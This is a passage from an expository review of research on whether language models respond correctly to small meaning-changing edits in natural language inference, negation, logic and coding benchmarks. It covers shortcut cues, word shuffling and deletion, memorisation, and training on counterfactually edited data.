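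This weakness appears in more than one kind of network. *Semantics Altering Modifications for Evaluating Comprehension in Machine Reading* (Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro, 2021) tested 12 network designs for reading comprehension and found that they consistently struggled when an edit changed the meaning of a text.

### Shuffled words

A model that relies mainly on which words occur should often keep its answer when the words are put in random order. In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) tested this by shuffling both sentences of each NLI item 100 times, so that no word stayed in its original position. They imagined a "Model C" that treats shuffled sentences as if they were normal and always gives the same label as before. This is the same as the edit-ignoring baseline.

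For 98.7% of the MNLI items, RoBERTa-large gave the correct label to at least one of the 100 shuffled versions. This figure is less informative than it looks, because a program guessing at random among three labels would do the same for practically every item.

When RoBERTa-large had labelled the original correctly, it gave the same label to 70.7% of the shuffled versions on average. Guessing would give about 33%, and Model C would give 100%. Even when the shuffled sentences kept hardly any neighbouring words together, the rate for RoBERTa-large and similar models was 66%. Word order therefore affected some answers, but the model could often reach the same label without the original order.

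A shuffled sentence may have no clear meaning, so a model that keeps the original label is not obviously wrong. Sinha and colleagues asked two experts to label 200 shuffled items. One expert matched the original labels on 58% of them and the other on 38%. RoBERTa-large matched all 200, but only because Sinha and colleagues had selected items that it got right. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what information the model uses than about how it compares with people.

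Models can learn to treat shuffled text differently without losing accuracy on normal text. Sinha and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to be as uncertain as possible about shuffled items, and its MNLI accuracy stayed at about 90.5%. *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (2023) added an "invalid" label for such items, which also made a BERT model highly sensitive to word order. So models can use word order, but ordinary fine-tuning seems to do little to make them use it. However, recognising scrambled text is much easier than working out how "may" affects an inference.

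### Could wrong labels explain the gap?

The expert check of the grammar-based edits implies that even a perfect model would score about 16 points lower on label-changing edits than on label-preserving ones. RoBERTa-large's gap on MNLI was at least 43 points, since it scored at most 42% on any label-changing edit and at least 85% on the label-preserving ones.

Wrong labels alone could explain the score of 5.43% only if about 95% of the labels for that edit were wrong. The check was small, but an error rate that high in one of the three main label-changing edits would probably have lowered the experts' overall agreement on label-changing edits to below 76%.

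### Could the model be reluctant to answer "neutral"?

Li and colleagues' label-changing edits always change the label to neutral, so a model that rarely predicted neutral would do badly on them whether or not it ignored the edits.

RoBERTa-large did not avoid the "neutral" label in general. About a third of MNLI items are neutral, and the model's overall accuracy was 90%. Even if all its mistakes had been on neutral items, it would have labeled about 70% of those items correctly, compared with 15% after adding "may". The model might still avoid "neutral" in particular circumstances, such as when the two sentences share most of their words, but that would also be a shortcut.

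Tests with other labels also count against the explanation that models are reluctant to answer "neutral". In ScoNe, the label changes to neutral in only about half of the sets, so this reluctance would not lower the score on the other half. RoBERTa scored 3% and 5%, so it must have failed on both halves.

Román Jaimes tested ELECTRA-Small on edited SNLI premises whose new label was always entailment or contradiction. The test has 468 pairs, each with an original and an edited premise for the same hypothesis. The model got 81.6% of the individual items right, and it got both items right in 63.5% of pairs, a measure called contrast consistency. That works out to 297 pairs with both items right, 170 with exactly one right and one with neither right.

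The 170 pairs fit a model that sometimes followed a cue in the hypothesis, because such a cue can give the right label for only one of the two items. If the model had failed because the hypothesis was hard to interpret, it should have got both items wrong more often. A version of ELECTRA-Small that saw only the hypothesis got 49.3% of the items right and had a contrast consistency of exactly zero.

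The comparison is imperfect because some labels may be wrong, since language models wrote and checked these edits under a stricter rule than SNLI's. But the edited label is never neutral, so a preference for or against "neutral" could not make a model fail so often on just one side of a pair.

### Could the constructions just be rare?

Li and colleagues suggest that the models did badly because MNLI has few sentences with "may" and lacks pairs with mismatched tenses. Rarity alone cannot be the reason, because it-clefts are rarer than "may" but lowered accuracy much less. In the part of MNLI that their grammar could handle, 0.227% of sentences are it-clefts and 0.580% contain "may" in this sense. It-clefts lowered RoBERTa-large's accuracy by 7 points, while adding "may" lowered it by 76.

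Rarity could still be part of the explanation. A model has little opportunity to learn how a rare construction affects the label, so it might ignore the construction. Ignoring an it-cleft is harmless because the cleft leaves the label unchanged, but ignoring "may" leads to a wrong answer when the word changes the label. Li and colleagues make a similar point about clefts.

In *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) distinguished a model's familiarity with a word from its ability to predict how that word affects the label. They took premises from the SNLI training set and made each hypothesis by replacing one word or short phrase. For example, in a sentence about a man holding a saxophone, they replaced "saxophone" with "electric guitar". All the replacement words occur in the training data, and crowd workers checked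 the labels. Most of the 8,193 pairs are contradictions.

A sentence always entails itself, so these replacements work like edits to one of two identical sentences. Synonyms leave the label as entailment, and words that exclude each other change it to contradiction. ESIM, a network that predates BERT, scored 99.7% on the synonyms and about 61% on everything else. A program that looked up the words in WordNet scored only 70.5% on the synonyms. Glockner and colleagues conclude that the neural networks probably did well on synonyms because the sentences overlapped so much, not because the networks recognised the synonyms.

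ESIM's accuracy on contradictions depended on how often the same two words, one in the premise and the other in the hypothesis, appeared in contradictions in the training set.

| Training contradictions with the same word pair | ESIM accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 40.2 |
| 1–4 | 70.6 |
| 5–9 | 91.4 |
| 10–49 | 92.1 |
| 50–99 | 97.5 |
| 100 or more | 98.5 |

Even in the first row, the words were familiar, but the model had never seen that pair lead to a contradiction. It scored 96.1% on colours, which are common in captions, and 3.3% on planets. A few relevant examples made a large difference, although word pairs that often appear together may also be easier for other reasons. Later models such as BERT and RoBERTa learned word meanings from much more pretraining than ESIM, so they probably need fewer examples of each pair.

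The results fit the scores on "may". The word certainly appeared many times in RoBERTa's pretraining data, but the NLI data contained few examples in which it turned an entailment or a contradiction into a neutral pair.

### Does the 42% score reflect another cue?

RoBERTa-large scored 42% with a past premise and a future hypothesis but only 5% with the tenses reversed. This suggests it had not learned that events at different times have little bearing on each other, since that would apply in either order.

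Hypothesis-only cues may explain this. By Román Jaimes's counts, 77% of hypotheses with "going to" and 71% of those with "about to" in the SNLI training data are neutral. Workers could write a neutral hypothesis by guessing what the people in a photograph would do next. A model that associates future wording with "neutral" would get many of the past-to-future items right without comparing the tenses. The cue wouldn't help with a future premise and a past hypothesis, because the future wording would be in the premise.

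This is an inference, since Li and colleagues did not test it. The counts are for two phrases in SNLI, whereas their edits usually add "will", and the 42% is for MNLI. The inference also assumes that their table of examples gives the tenses in the right order. One test would be to put both sentences in the future tense, which should leave most labels unchanged. If the model then predicted "neutral" more often, the cause would be the future wording rather than a mismatch in tense.

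### When the gap should shrink or reverse

Real models respond to some edits and ignore others. Suppose a model responds to a share n of the edits and gets a share r of those items right, whether or not the label changes. It ignores the remaining edits and repeats its old answers, which were right with probability a. Its scores are then

label-preserving: (1 − n)a + nr

label-changing: at most (1 − n)(1 − a) + nr

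and the gap is at least (1 − n)(2a − 1). For a model with 90% accuracy on the originals, the minimum gap is 80 points if it ignores every edit, 40 if it ignores half and 8 if it ignores a tenth.

The gap should therefore shrink as a model learns how more kinds of edits affect the label. It should also shrink if the edit changes the cue along with the label. This may be why the BERT model that Kaushik and colleagues tested lost 36 points when crowd workers rewrote the premise but only 16 when they rewrote the hypothesis, since a new hypothesis can contain a new cue that points to the new label.

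The gap can reverse even if the model ignores the edits, because 2a − 1 is negative when a is below 50%. A system that always answers "contradiction" would show this on NLI4CT-P, the set of statements about clinical trials. The originals of the label-changing edits are all entailments, so a is zero and the system scores 100% after the edit. The fine-tuned Meditron-7B behaved much like this. The value of a must therefore be measured on the same originals that the editors changed, because accuracy on a whole test set can hide a strong preference for one label.

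The two systems that used GPT-4 probably showed the reversal because r was lower on the label-preserving edits, many of which added unsupported medical definitions. A tendency to answer "contradiction" may also have contributed.

Some of the synonym replacements changed the correct label, which is the opposite of the problem with "may". Sanwal kept the old labels, so the 17.4-point loss means that ELECTRA-small changed at least 17.4% of its answers, and some of the new answers were probably right.

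A shortcut could explain others. If the premise and hypothesis both say that a man "talks" on a cellphone, replacing the hypothesis's verb with a synonym reduces the overlap between the sentences. A model that relies on overlap would then be less likely to answer "entailment", even if the new word meant exactly the same. The same shortcut would also make the model under-sensitive to edits that change the meaning but keep the overlap. If ELECTRA-small relied on this shortcut, it should have lost more accuracy on entailed items whose replaced word also appears in the premise than on other entailed items, once people had checked the labels.

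## Do large language models still miss label-changing edits?

Most of the low scores on label-changing edits come from encoders trained on SNLI or MNLI. Prompted language models may not have learned the same shortcuts. She et al. (2023) tested this with ScoNe, which groups sentence pairs into sets of six with different negations. They ran it on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions.

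### InstructGPT on negation

She and her colleagues wrote six prompts and tried each one with and without solved examples. One short prompt puts the two sentences into the frame "If …, then …. Is this true?" A longer one has the model explain its reasoning before it answers. They counted a reply containing "yes" as entailment and any other reply as neutral. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from text-davinci-003, the better of the two versions they tested.

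| Condition | Long prompt, solved examples | Short prompt, no examples | Short prompt, solved examples | A program that ignores negation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No negation | 99 | 98 | 94 | 100 |
| One negation, not affecting the noun | 97 | 86 | 90 | 100 |
| Two negations, neither affecting the noun | 98 | 80 | 94 | 100 |
| Two negations that cancel out | 89 | 43 | 64 | 100 |
| One negation, affecting the noun | 69 | 66 | 36 | 0 |
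| Two negations, one affecting the noun | 43 | 47 | 37 | 0 |
| Overall | 82 | 70 | 69 | 67 |

The long prompt with solved examples had the best overall score, 82%. But InstructGPT scored only 69% and 43% in the two conditions where exactly one negation affects the noun, and a constant answer would score 50% there. Its contrast consistency can therefore be no higher than 43%. (The running text of the paper gives 48% for the last condition, but 43% fits the overall score better.)

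She and her colleagues compare these errors to those of a program that ignores negation. The comparison fits RoBERTa, which scored 3% and 5% in the same two conditions, better than it fits InstructGPT. InstructGPT responded to many of the edits, though not reliably. With the long prompt, it must have been right both without a negation and with a single negation affecting the noun in at least 68% of the sets, since 0.99 + 0.69 − 1 = 0.68.

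Solved examples often made this worse. For four of the six prompts, they lowered accuracy in both conditions where one negation affects the noun and mostly raised it in the others. With the short prompt in the table, accuracy on a single negation affecting the noun fell from 66% to 36%, but the overall score hardly changed.

She and colleagues then asked the same model to finish 74 stories in a way that fit. In one, Glen is not a fan of learning math and finds out that his new school requires a calculus course. Each story had three versions: one without negation, one with a negation that mattered and one with a negation that did not. The researchers judged 92% of the endings coherent when the model was given no solved examples and 95% when it was given some, leaving out the few on which they disagreed.

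So InstructGPT could often use a negation correctly when it did not have to give an NLI label. But the stories may also be easier than the NLI items. A story can have many acceptable endings, while an NLI item has only one correct label. "Not a fan" is also a familiar phrase that suggests an unhappy ending, whereas in ScoNe the model has to work out that the negation reverses the usual relation between "horse" and "racehorse".

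### Later scores on ScoNe

In *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, Tan and Blanco (2026) tested three small language models on ScoNe without giving them solved examples. Qwen2-0.5B scored 50.0%, Llama3.2-1B 49.2% and Llama3.2-3B 53.4%, all close to the 50% that a model would get by always giving the same answer. They then trained the models further to predict, from one Wikipedia sentence, whether the next would contain a negation. When those negations were words like "unable" and "careless", Llama3.2-3B's score rose to 64.4%.

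The gain may have little to do with negation. A program that ignores every negation gets 67% on ScoNe, so a model could improve from 53% to 64% just by getting better at comparing the nouns. In NMoNLI, the dataset from which She and colleagues built ScoNe, a single negation affects the noun in every pair. Tan and Blanco report that the further training raised the same model's accuracy on NMoNLI only from 48.5% to 50.0%.

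Their question-answering results come closer to comparing edit types. CondaQA asks the same questions about a passage and about edited versions of it. Before the further training, Llama3.2-3B was right on both versions in 62.5% of cases when the edit was a paraphrase. This fell to 30.1% when the edit changed what a negation applied to, and to less than 29% when it removed the negation. A model that often gives the same answer for both versions would produce this pattern.

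Llama3.2-3B is a very small model by current standards. In *LangProBe*, Tan, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tested stronger models, including GPT-4o and o1-mini, on 16 tasks, one of which was ScoNe, to find out which multi-step prompting methods are worth their cost. Their main comparison averages the scores of all six models, so we can't tell from it how well any one model handled negation.

Language models can also be over-sensitive to how a negation is worded. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that accuracy differed greatly between negations written as a prefix and those written with the word "not", although the content was the same.

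### Single edits to logic problems

Thatikonda and colleagues made the most direct comparison of label-changing and label-preserving edits for newer language models. They used logic problems and recomputed the answers with a solver after each edit. Two of their datasets, FOLIO and Logical Deduction, had enough edits of both kinds. FOLIO is much like NLI, with several premises and a conclusion that is true, false or uncertain. Logical Deduction has puzzles about the order of objects, such as books on a shelf. They left the third dataset, AR-LSAT, out of this comparison because only 22 of its law-school admission questions had a usable label-changing edit.

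Each edit changed one logical operator. In FOLIO, an edit could turn "or" into "and", switch between "or" and "one or the other but not both", or delete a "not". In Logical Deduction, an edit swapped "less than" with "greater than", or "equal" with "not equal". The models reasoned step by step before answering. Each cell below gives percent accuracy on the original problems, then on the edited ones. The number in most model names is the model's size in billions of parameters.

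| Model | FOLIO, label stays the same | FOLIO, label changes | Logical Deduction, label stays the same | Logical Deduction, label changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma3-1B | 47.1 → 41.5 | 54.0 → 26.7 | 33.3 → 29.3 | 18.5 → 21.3 |
| Gemma3-4B | 72.1 → 74.4 | 72.0 → 42.7 | 46.3 → 43.4 | 31.2 → 30.9 |
| Gemma3-12B | 79.4 → 85.3 | 74.0 → 58.0 | 85.4 → 88.8 | 80.3 → 72.6 |
| Gemma3-27B | 76.5 → 80.0 | 80.0 → 56.7 | 87.0 → 89.8 | 87.3 → 74.3 |
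| Llama3-8B | 52.9 → 58.2 | 54.0 → 32.7 | 69.1 → 65.1 | 49.7 → 41.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 88.2 → 88.1 | 94.0 → 71.3 | 97.6 → 96.9 | 95.5 → 95.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 70.6 → 70.1 | 58.0 → 53.3 | 68.3 → 71.4 | 65.6 → 57.4 |

On FOLIO, label-preserving edits changed accuracy by less than 6 points, while label-changing edits lowered it for every model, by 21 points on average. The label-changing figures come from only 50 problems, and the drop was statistically significant for four of the seven models. On Logical Deduction, label-changing edits lowered accuracy less. It fell by 13 points for Gemma3-27B and 8 for Gemma3-12B, the only significant drops, and barely fell for Qwen3-4B.

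Unlike RoBERTa on ScoNe, these models often changed their answers after a label-changing edit. Qwen3-4B scored 71% on the edited FOLIO examples, where repeating its original answers would have scored at most 6%. Gemma3-27B scored 57%, where repeating its original answers would have scored at most 20%.

Thatikonda and colleagues also counted how often models gave the original answer after an edit had changed the label. On FOLIO, the rate ranged from 16% of edits for Qwen3-4B to 42% for Llama3-8B. On Logical Deduction, it ranged from 3% for Qwen3-4B to 24% for Gemma3-1B. They treat a rate above 10% as a sign that a model is falling back on the old answer, possibly because it has seen the problem before.

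That threshold is too low for FOLIO. It has three possible answers, so after the edit the original answer is one of two wrong ones, and a model choosing between them at random would give it in half of its errors. Qwen3-4B was wrong on about 29% of the edited problems and gave the original answer on 16%, which is close to half of its errors. Gemma3-27B was wrong on about 43% and gave the original answer on 28%, somewhat more than chance would predict. Logical Deduction provides better evidence because many of its puzzles have more than two wrong options. Even so, the original answer made up about half of Gemma3-27B's errors there.

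The edited problems may also be harder. Thatikonda and colleagues note that reaching the new answer often takes substantially different reasoning, which could explain some of the large drops. On FOLIO, general knowledge may also contribute, because an edit can make a premise false in the real world. Their instructions for rewriting FOLIO sentences give the example of changing "No fish are plants" to "All fish are plants". They told the models to use only the information in the problem, but a model that did not fully comply might give the original answer. Puzzles about the order of books do not have this complication, and the drops on them were smaller.

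### Stable accuracy can hide changing answers

In another experiment, Thatikonda and colleagues made successive label-preserving edits to the same problem, and accuracy barely changed. Gemma3-27B scored 81.2% on the 117 original FOLIO problems and 82.1% after one edit, a net gain of one correct answer.

But only 68 of the 117 problems could take an edit, and Gemma3-27B went from right to wrong or from wrong to right on 11 of them. For the total to rise by one, it must have gained six problems and lost five. Thatikonda and colleagues call the share of edited problems on which this happens the flip rate:

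flip rate = (wrong to right + right to wrong) / all edited problems

The flip rate can be 16% here even though accuracy rose by less than one point, because the flip rate depends on the sum of the two counts and the change in accuracy depends on their difference.

The accuracy figures also look stable partly because Thatikonda and colleagues reuse the model's answer to the original problem when no further edits are available. After two edits, 91 of the 117 FOLIO answers are reused, so the model's answers to the other 26 could not have changed the overall accuracy much.

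Some flips may be due to chance rather than the edits, since the models' output is slightly random and a model might answer the same problem differently on a second attempt. Measuring the flip rate across repeated runs of the unedited problems would show how much of the 16% comes from this randomness.

Thatikonda and colleagues also ran the repeated label-preserving edits on a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reasons before answering by default. After one edit, its flip rate was 12% on FOLIO and 1% on Logical Deduction. They did not include it in the comparison with label-changing edits, which used seven small or mid-sized models.

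### Deleting words

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested a wider range of models. They deleted all the words of one type, such as nouns, or shuffled the words, and checked whether the models still gave the original label. These changes differ from minimal label-changing edits because an item without its nouns may have no clear label, so a model that keeps its old answer is not necessarily wrong. The test measures how much of a model's accuracy can come from the remaining words.

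They compare models by the share of above-chance accuracy that survives:

R = 100 × (accuracy after deletion − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

For example, Qwen3.8-27B scored 88.9% on MNLI and lost 20.4 points when nouns were removed. Chance is 33.3%, so the model kept 63% of its margin above chance (35.2 of 55.6 points). The table gives results for MNLI and for ANLI, which is deliberately difficult.

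| Model | MNLI accuracy (%) | Kept without nouns (%) | ANLI accuracy (%) | Kept without nouns (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8 | 72 | 56.1 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 70 | 61.6 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 68 | 51.4 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 63 | 75.2 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 56 | 71.4 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 49 | 57.7 | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 47 | 55.6 | 25 |
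| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 36 | 63.6 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7, reasoning first | 71.8 | 43 | 77.9 | 38 |

The models that answered directly kept 36–72% of their above-chance accuracy on MNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI. RoBERTa kept the most on MNLI, at 72%, and the language models that answered directly kept at most 70%. Size made little difference, since OLMo 3 32B and OLMo 3 7B, which had the same training data, kept almost the same share on MNLI.

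Raw accuracy can make a model look more fragile than it is, because deleting words may push it towards one answer. When nouns were deleted, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of the MNLI items. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this by subtracting each label's average score before choosing the highest, which raised the share it kept from 22% to 49%. Mistral Large 3 does not provide scores, so they could not correct its 36%, which is probably too low.

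### Memory or shortcuts?

MNLI is old and widely copied, so a language model might stay accurate after the nouns are deleted because it recognises the items. If so, its accuracy should drop less on items whose text appeared in its training data than on other items.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the public training data of the OLMo models for text from the datasets' premises. They found long word sequences from 72% of the premises in the first round of ANLI and 21% of the premises in MNLI. The models had therefore probably seen more of ANLI's source text, yet they lost more accuracy on ANLI. Across four open models, four datasets and five kinds of change, items with a match in the training data differed reliably from items without one in only 7 of 80 comparisons, and not always in the same direction. The search would miss reworded copies, and it covered the training data of an earlier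 OLMo version.

The newly written items, which no model could have seen, are stronger evidence. Two language models outside the experiment wrote the hypotheses for the items in MNLI's style and for those that avoid its cues, and 14 volunteers checked the labels. Another 52 items pair sentences from different versions of new Wikipedia articles, bringing the total to 368.

With nouns deleted, all eight language models did better on the MNLI-style items than on the items without cues. The order reversed when Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted everything except nouns and verbs. The seven models they tested this way kept 42–59% on the MNLI-style items and 62–74% on the items without cues. This deletion removes "not", "no" and "never", and 39% of the MNLI-style contradictions contain a negation word. The reversal suggests that the items without cues are not simply more fragile, since they would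 then have lost more both times.

Hypotheses in the group without cues are also longer, and most items have a label from only one volunteer. The labels of the MNLI-style items are also easier to predict from the hypothesis alone than those in MNLI. A classifier trained only on MNLI hypotheses labelled 65.5% of the MNLI-style items correctly, compared with 54.3% of the items in MNLI.

On MNLI itself, the evidence for shortcuts is clearest in Qwen3.8-27B and the two OLMo models. When nouns were removed, these models lost 2 to 7.5 points less on items that the hypothesis-only classifier got right than on the rest. The models that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis accessed through a provider, such as GPT-4o, did not show this difference. They may have memorised some of MNLI, or they may use cues that the classifier cannot detect, such as word overlap.

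There is indirect evidence that word overlap still affects large language models. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal representations of a sentence, a paraphrase of it and a sentence with similar words but a different meaning. In Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, the original sentence was often closer to the one with similar words than to its paraphrase, even in the later layers. But the study measured distances between representations, and a model might still give the right NLI label.

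A model can also keep its accuracy for reasons other than shortcuts. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed all the evidence from yes/no questions in BioASQ, a biomedical dataset. The models kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance, probably because they had already learned many of the answers.

These experiments also do not show that the models follow a cue when the premise contradicts it, since without the nouns they may have little other evidence to use. A label-changing edit leaves the evidence in place and can make it contradict the cue.

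### The model that reasons first

Of the eight language models, only Grok 4.7 reasoned before answering, and only it had a similar share on both datasets (43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI). It was more accurate on the intact ANLI items than on the intact MNLI items.

This may not mean that reasoning removes shortcuts. On the newly written items, Grok 4.7 kept 50% without nouns in the MNLI style and 42% on the items that avoid cues, and the other models differed in the same direction. Grok 4.7 departs from the pattern mainly because it kept more on ANLI than any other model, not because it kept unusually little on MNLI. The result also comes from a single model, tested on 400 items per task and scored without the correction for favouring one label.

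### Small edits to programming problems

In a study of programming problems, models also often missed a changed word. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, changed key words in 50 problems, such as "max" to "min", and ran the code from six models on the original tests. About 54% of the programs failed those tests, which the researchers count as a response to the edit. The other 46% still solved the old problem. Versions of the models that reason first did no better. The 54% is a rough measure, because a program can fail the old tests without solving the new problem, some edited problems may have the same solution as before, and the edits accumulated over up to ten steps. The original function name also stayed in the prompt, where it could contradict the new wording. When the researchers replaced it with a neutral name, the share of programs that still passed fell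 to 34%.

### Leading models in 2026

The leading models of 2026 appear to have no published scores on ScoNe or any other NLI contrast set. They could perform much better than the older results suggest, since InstructGPT dates from 2022 and the largest model in the comparison of single logical edits has 27 billion parameters. Newer models are far better at long chains of reasoning, which could help them work out what a negation applies to, but it isn't known whether they do so reliably on short NLI items.

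## Does training on edited examples teach the task or a new shortcut?

Some of these failures are easy to fix with training. Li and colleagues added grammar-edited versions of training pairs to MNLI and fine-tuned their four models on the larger set. The added pairs included about 13,000 with it-clefts, about 13,000 with "may" in the premise, and about 3,000 each for passives and the two tense edits. The table gives percentages for RoBERTa-large on MNLI, without and with the added pairs.

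| Edit | Edited items right, without | Edited items right, with | Both answers right, without | Both answers right, with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future premise, past hypothesis | 5.43 | 99.10 | 1.8 | 92.8 |
| Past premise, future hypothesis | 41.98 | 99.62 | 34.0 | 92.8 |
| "May" in the premise | 15.13 | 99.11 | 8.1 | 91.4 |
| It-cleft in both sentences | 85.17 | 89.80 | 84.0 | 88.4 |
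| Passive in both sentences | 90.99 | 91.85 | 90.1 | 90.6 |

Accuracy on ordinary MNLI items hardly changed. It rose from 90.01% to 90.14% on the genres in the training data and fell from 90.34% to 89.84% on the others.

The 99% scores are suspiciously high. Experts had rejected about 24% of the labels after label-changing edits, so RoBERTa-large could only reach 99% by following the rules on nearly all the items where the experts thought the rules were wrong. The same would be true if the actual error rate were 10%.

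### What did the model learn about "may"?

Li and colleagues themselves write that the models may have memorised the "trick" that "may" and a change from past to future tense go with the neutral label, and they leave the question to future work.

Predicting neutral whenever the premise contains "may" fits the added data perfectly, because every added pair with "may" is labeled neutral. Ordinary MNLI pairs contain some counterexamples, but probably not many. If "may" is as rare in all premises as in the sentences that the grammar could handle (0.58%), roughly 2,300 premises contain it, and about 1,500 of those pairs are entailments or contradictions. The trick would then be right for about 90% of the pairs with "may" in the premise across the whole training set.

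Li and colleagues cite results on combinations of edits that were not in the added data as evidence that the models had learned something systematic. These results are for RoBERTa-large.

| Combination | Without the added pairs (%) | With the added pairs (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Past premise, future hypothesis, passive | 32.79 | 98.36 |
| Future premise, past hypothesis, passive | 6.78 | 94.92 |
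| Past premise, future hypothesis, it-cleft | 34.38 | 87.50 |
| Future premise, past hypothesis, it-cleft | 6.18 | 76.06 |

The improvement is real, but the correct label for all of these combinations is also neutral. A model that had learned only the shortcut would label them correctly whenever it recognised the tenses in the rearranged sentence. The results therefore show that what the model learned carries over to new wording, but they don't show whether it learned the task or the shortcut.

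The it-cleft results are harder to explain if the models understand tense, since a cleft does not change when something happens. On the last combination, the smaller BERT scored only 46.72%. In the added data, examples changed only by a cleft always kept their original label, so the models may have learned to treat a cleft as a sign that nothing had changed.

A test that separates the two readings would put "may" where it leaves the label alone. These items are invented.

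| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label | Answer from the trick |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The dog may be chasing a ball. | The dog is eating a bone. | Neutral | Neutral |
| The dog, which may be hungry, is chasing a ball. | The dog is eating a bone. | Contradiction | Neutral |
| The dog, which may be hungry, is chasing a ball. | An animal is chasing a ball. | Entailment | Neutral |
| The dog may be chasing a ball. | An animal may be chasing a ball. | Entailment | Neutral |

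The test would also need control items with "which looks hungry" in place of "which may be hungry", in case the extra clause causes errors by itself. If a model did well on the controls and the first row but answered neutral in the other rows, it would have learned the shortcut.

### A partial rule for negation

The ScoNe dataset already has this kind of control because some of its negations leave the label unchanged. She et al. used it to test what DeBERTa learns from further training on MoNLI, an older dataset of similar pairs. About half of the MoNLI pairs have no negation. In the other half, a single negation affects the noun and reverses the usual relation between, say, "horse" and "racehorse".

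The last two columns of the table give the scores of two simple rules. One reverses the relation if the sentence has exactly one negation of any kind. The other reverses it if any negation affects the noun.

| Condition | DeBERTa before MoNLI (%) | DeBERTa after MoNLI (%) | "Exactly one negation" (%) | "Any negation affecting the noun" (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No negation | 82.0 | 96.2 | 100 | 100 |
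| One negation, not affecting the noun | 86.0 | 87.5 | 0 | 100 |
| Two negations, neither affecting the noun | 81.5 | 99.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Two negations that cancel out | 91.0 | 8.9 | 100 | 0 |
| One negation, affecting the noun | 5.0 | 100.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Two negations, one affecting the noun | 5.0 | 100.0 | 0 | 100 |

DeBERTa's average accuracy over the six conditions rose from 58% to 82%. But its accuracy on negations that cancel out fell from 91.0% to 8.9%, so its contrast consistency could be at most 8.9%.

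She et al. list the "exactly one negation" rule among the flawed programs that a model might learn, but it does not fit these scores. The second rule fits them well. DeBERTa had learned to tell whether a negation affects the noun, which is a good part of the task, but it then reversed the relation only once, however many negations affected it. MoNLI examples never have more than one negation, so nothing in the training data contradicts this rule.

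DeBERTa had different weaknesses when trained on other data. Trained on MED, a crowdsourced dataset that includes many inferences of this type, it scored 97.0% or more when exactly one negation affects the noun and 58.9% when two negations cancel out. Trained on a dataset made by adding negations to ordinary NLI pairs, it scored 37.0% and 29.0% in the two conditions where one negation affects the noun.

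When She and colleagues trained DeBERTa on MoNLI plus ScoNe's training items, it scored 100% in all six conditions. The nouns that change between premise and hypothesis differ in the training and test items, so the model had not just memorised pairs such as "horse" and "racehorse". But more than one rule could produce a perfect score. For example, one program that solves ScoNe reverses the relation only if exactly one negation affects the noun. It would fail on three stacked negations, which together also reverse the relation, but no ScoNe item has three.

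### Edits made by people

Crowd workers' edits are more varied than those generated by a grammar, and harder to recognise. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to tell edited SNLI pairs from originals, and it scored 64.8% on new premises and 69.7% on new hypotheses, close to the 66.7% it would get by always answering "edited". A model trained on these pairs would therefore struggle to apply one rule to edited items and another to originals.

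They also fine-tuned BERT for NLI on several mixtures of original and edited pairs. The scores are percentages.

| Training pairs | Originals | New premise | New hypothesis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8,300 unedited | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 1,670 originals and 6,600 edited | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| 3,300 with new premises only | 50.6 | 66.3 | 50.1 |
| 3,300 with new hypotheses only | 71.9 | 47.4 | 67.0 |

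Training on the mixture raised accuracy on new premises by 20 points and lowered it on originals by about 4, compared with training on the same number of unedited pairs. Accuracy on new premises also exceeded the 54.3% that BERT reached after training on 500,000 unedited pairs. The mixture also weakened the hypothesis-only cues. A network given only hypotheses scored 60.2% on originals after training on unedited pairs and 44.0% after training on the mixture.

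However, the edited test items came from the same editing task as the training items. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) tested whether the benefit extends to MNLI, whose sentences come from other sources. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on the mixture, on five samples of 8,300 unedited SNLI pairs, and on the 1,700 originals alone. The mixture did better than the originals alone but no better than the same number of unedited pairs.

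A likely reason is that five versions of one item are less varied than five separate items. The mixture contained about 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the unedited pairs. Huang and colleagues assume, based on earlier work, that an edit takes a worker as long as writing a new item. If so, there is no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data.

RoBERTa did worse on one test after training on the mixture than after training on either the unedited pairs or the originals alone. The test adds the phrase "and false is not true" to every MNLI hypothesis, which introduces the word "not" without changing the labels.

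Sentiment analysis gave better results. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT on original and edited film reviews, and it scored 85.1% on Amazon product reviews, compared with 80.0% after training on the same number of unedited film reviews.

### Edits teach what they change

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, attribute the disappointing NLI results to the features that workers left unedited. Suppose the premise says that a woman's two children are eating a pizza, and a worker turns an entailed hypothesis into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". The word "two" appears in both versions, once with each label, so a model trained on this pair learns that the number does not matter, even though changing "two" to "three" would also have produced a contradiction.

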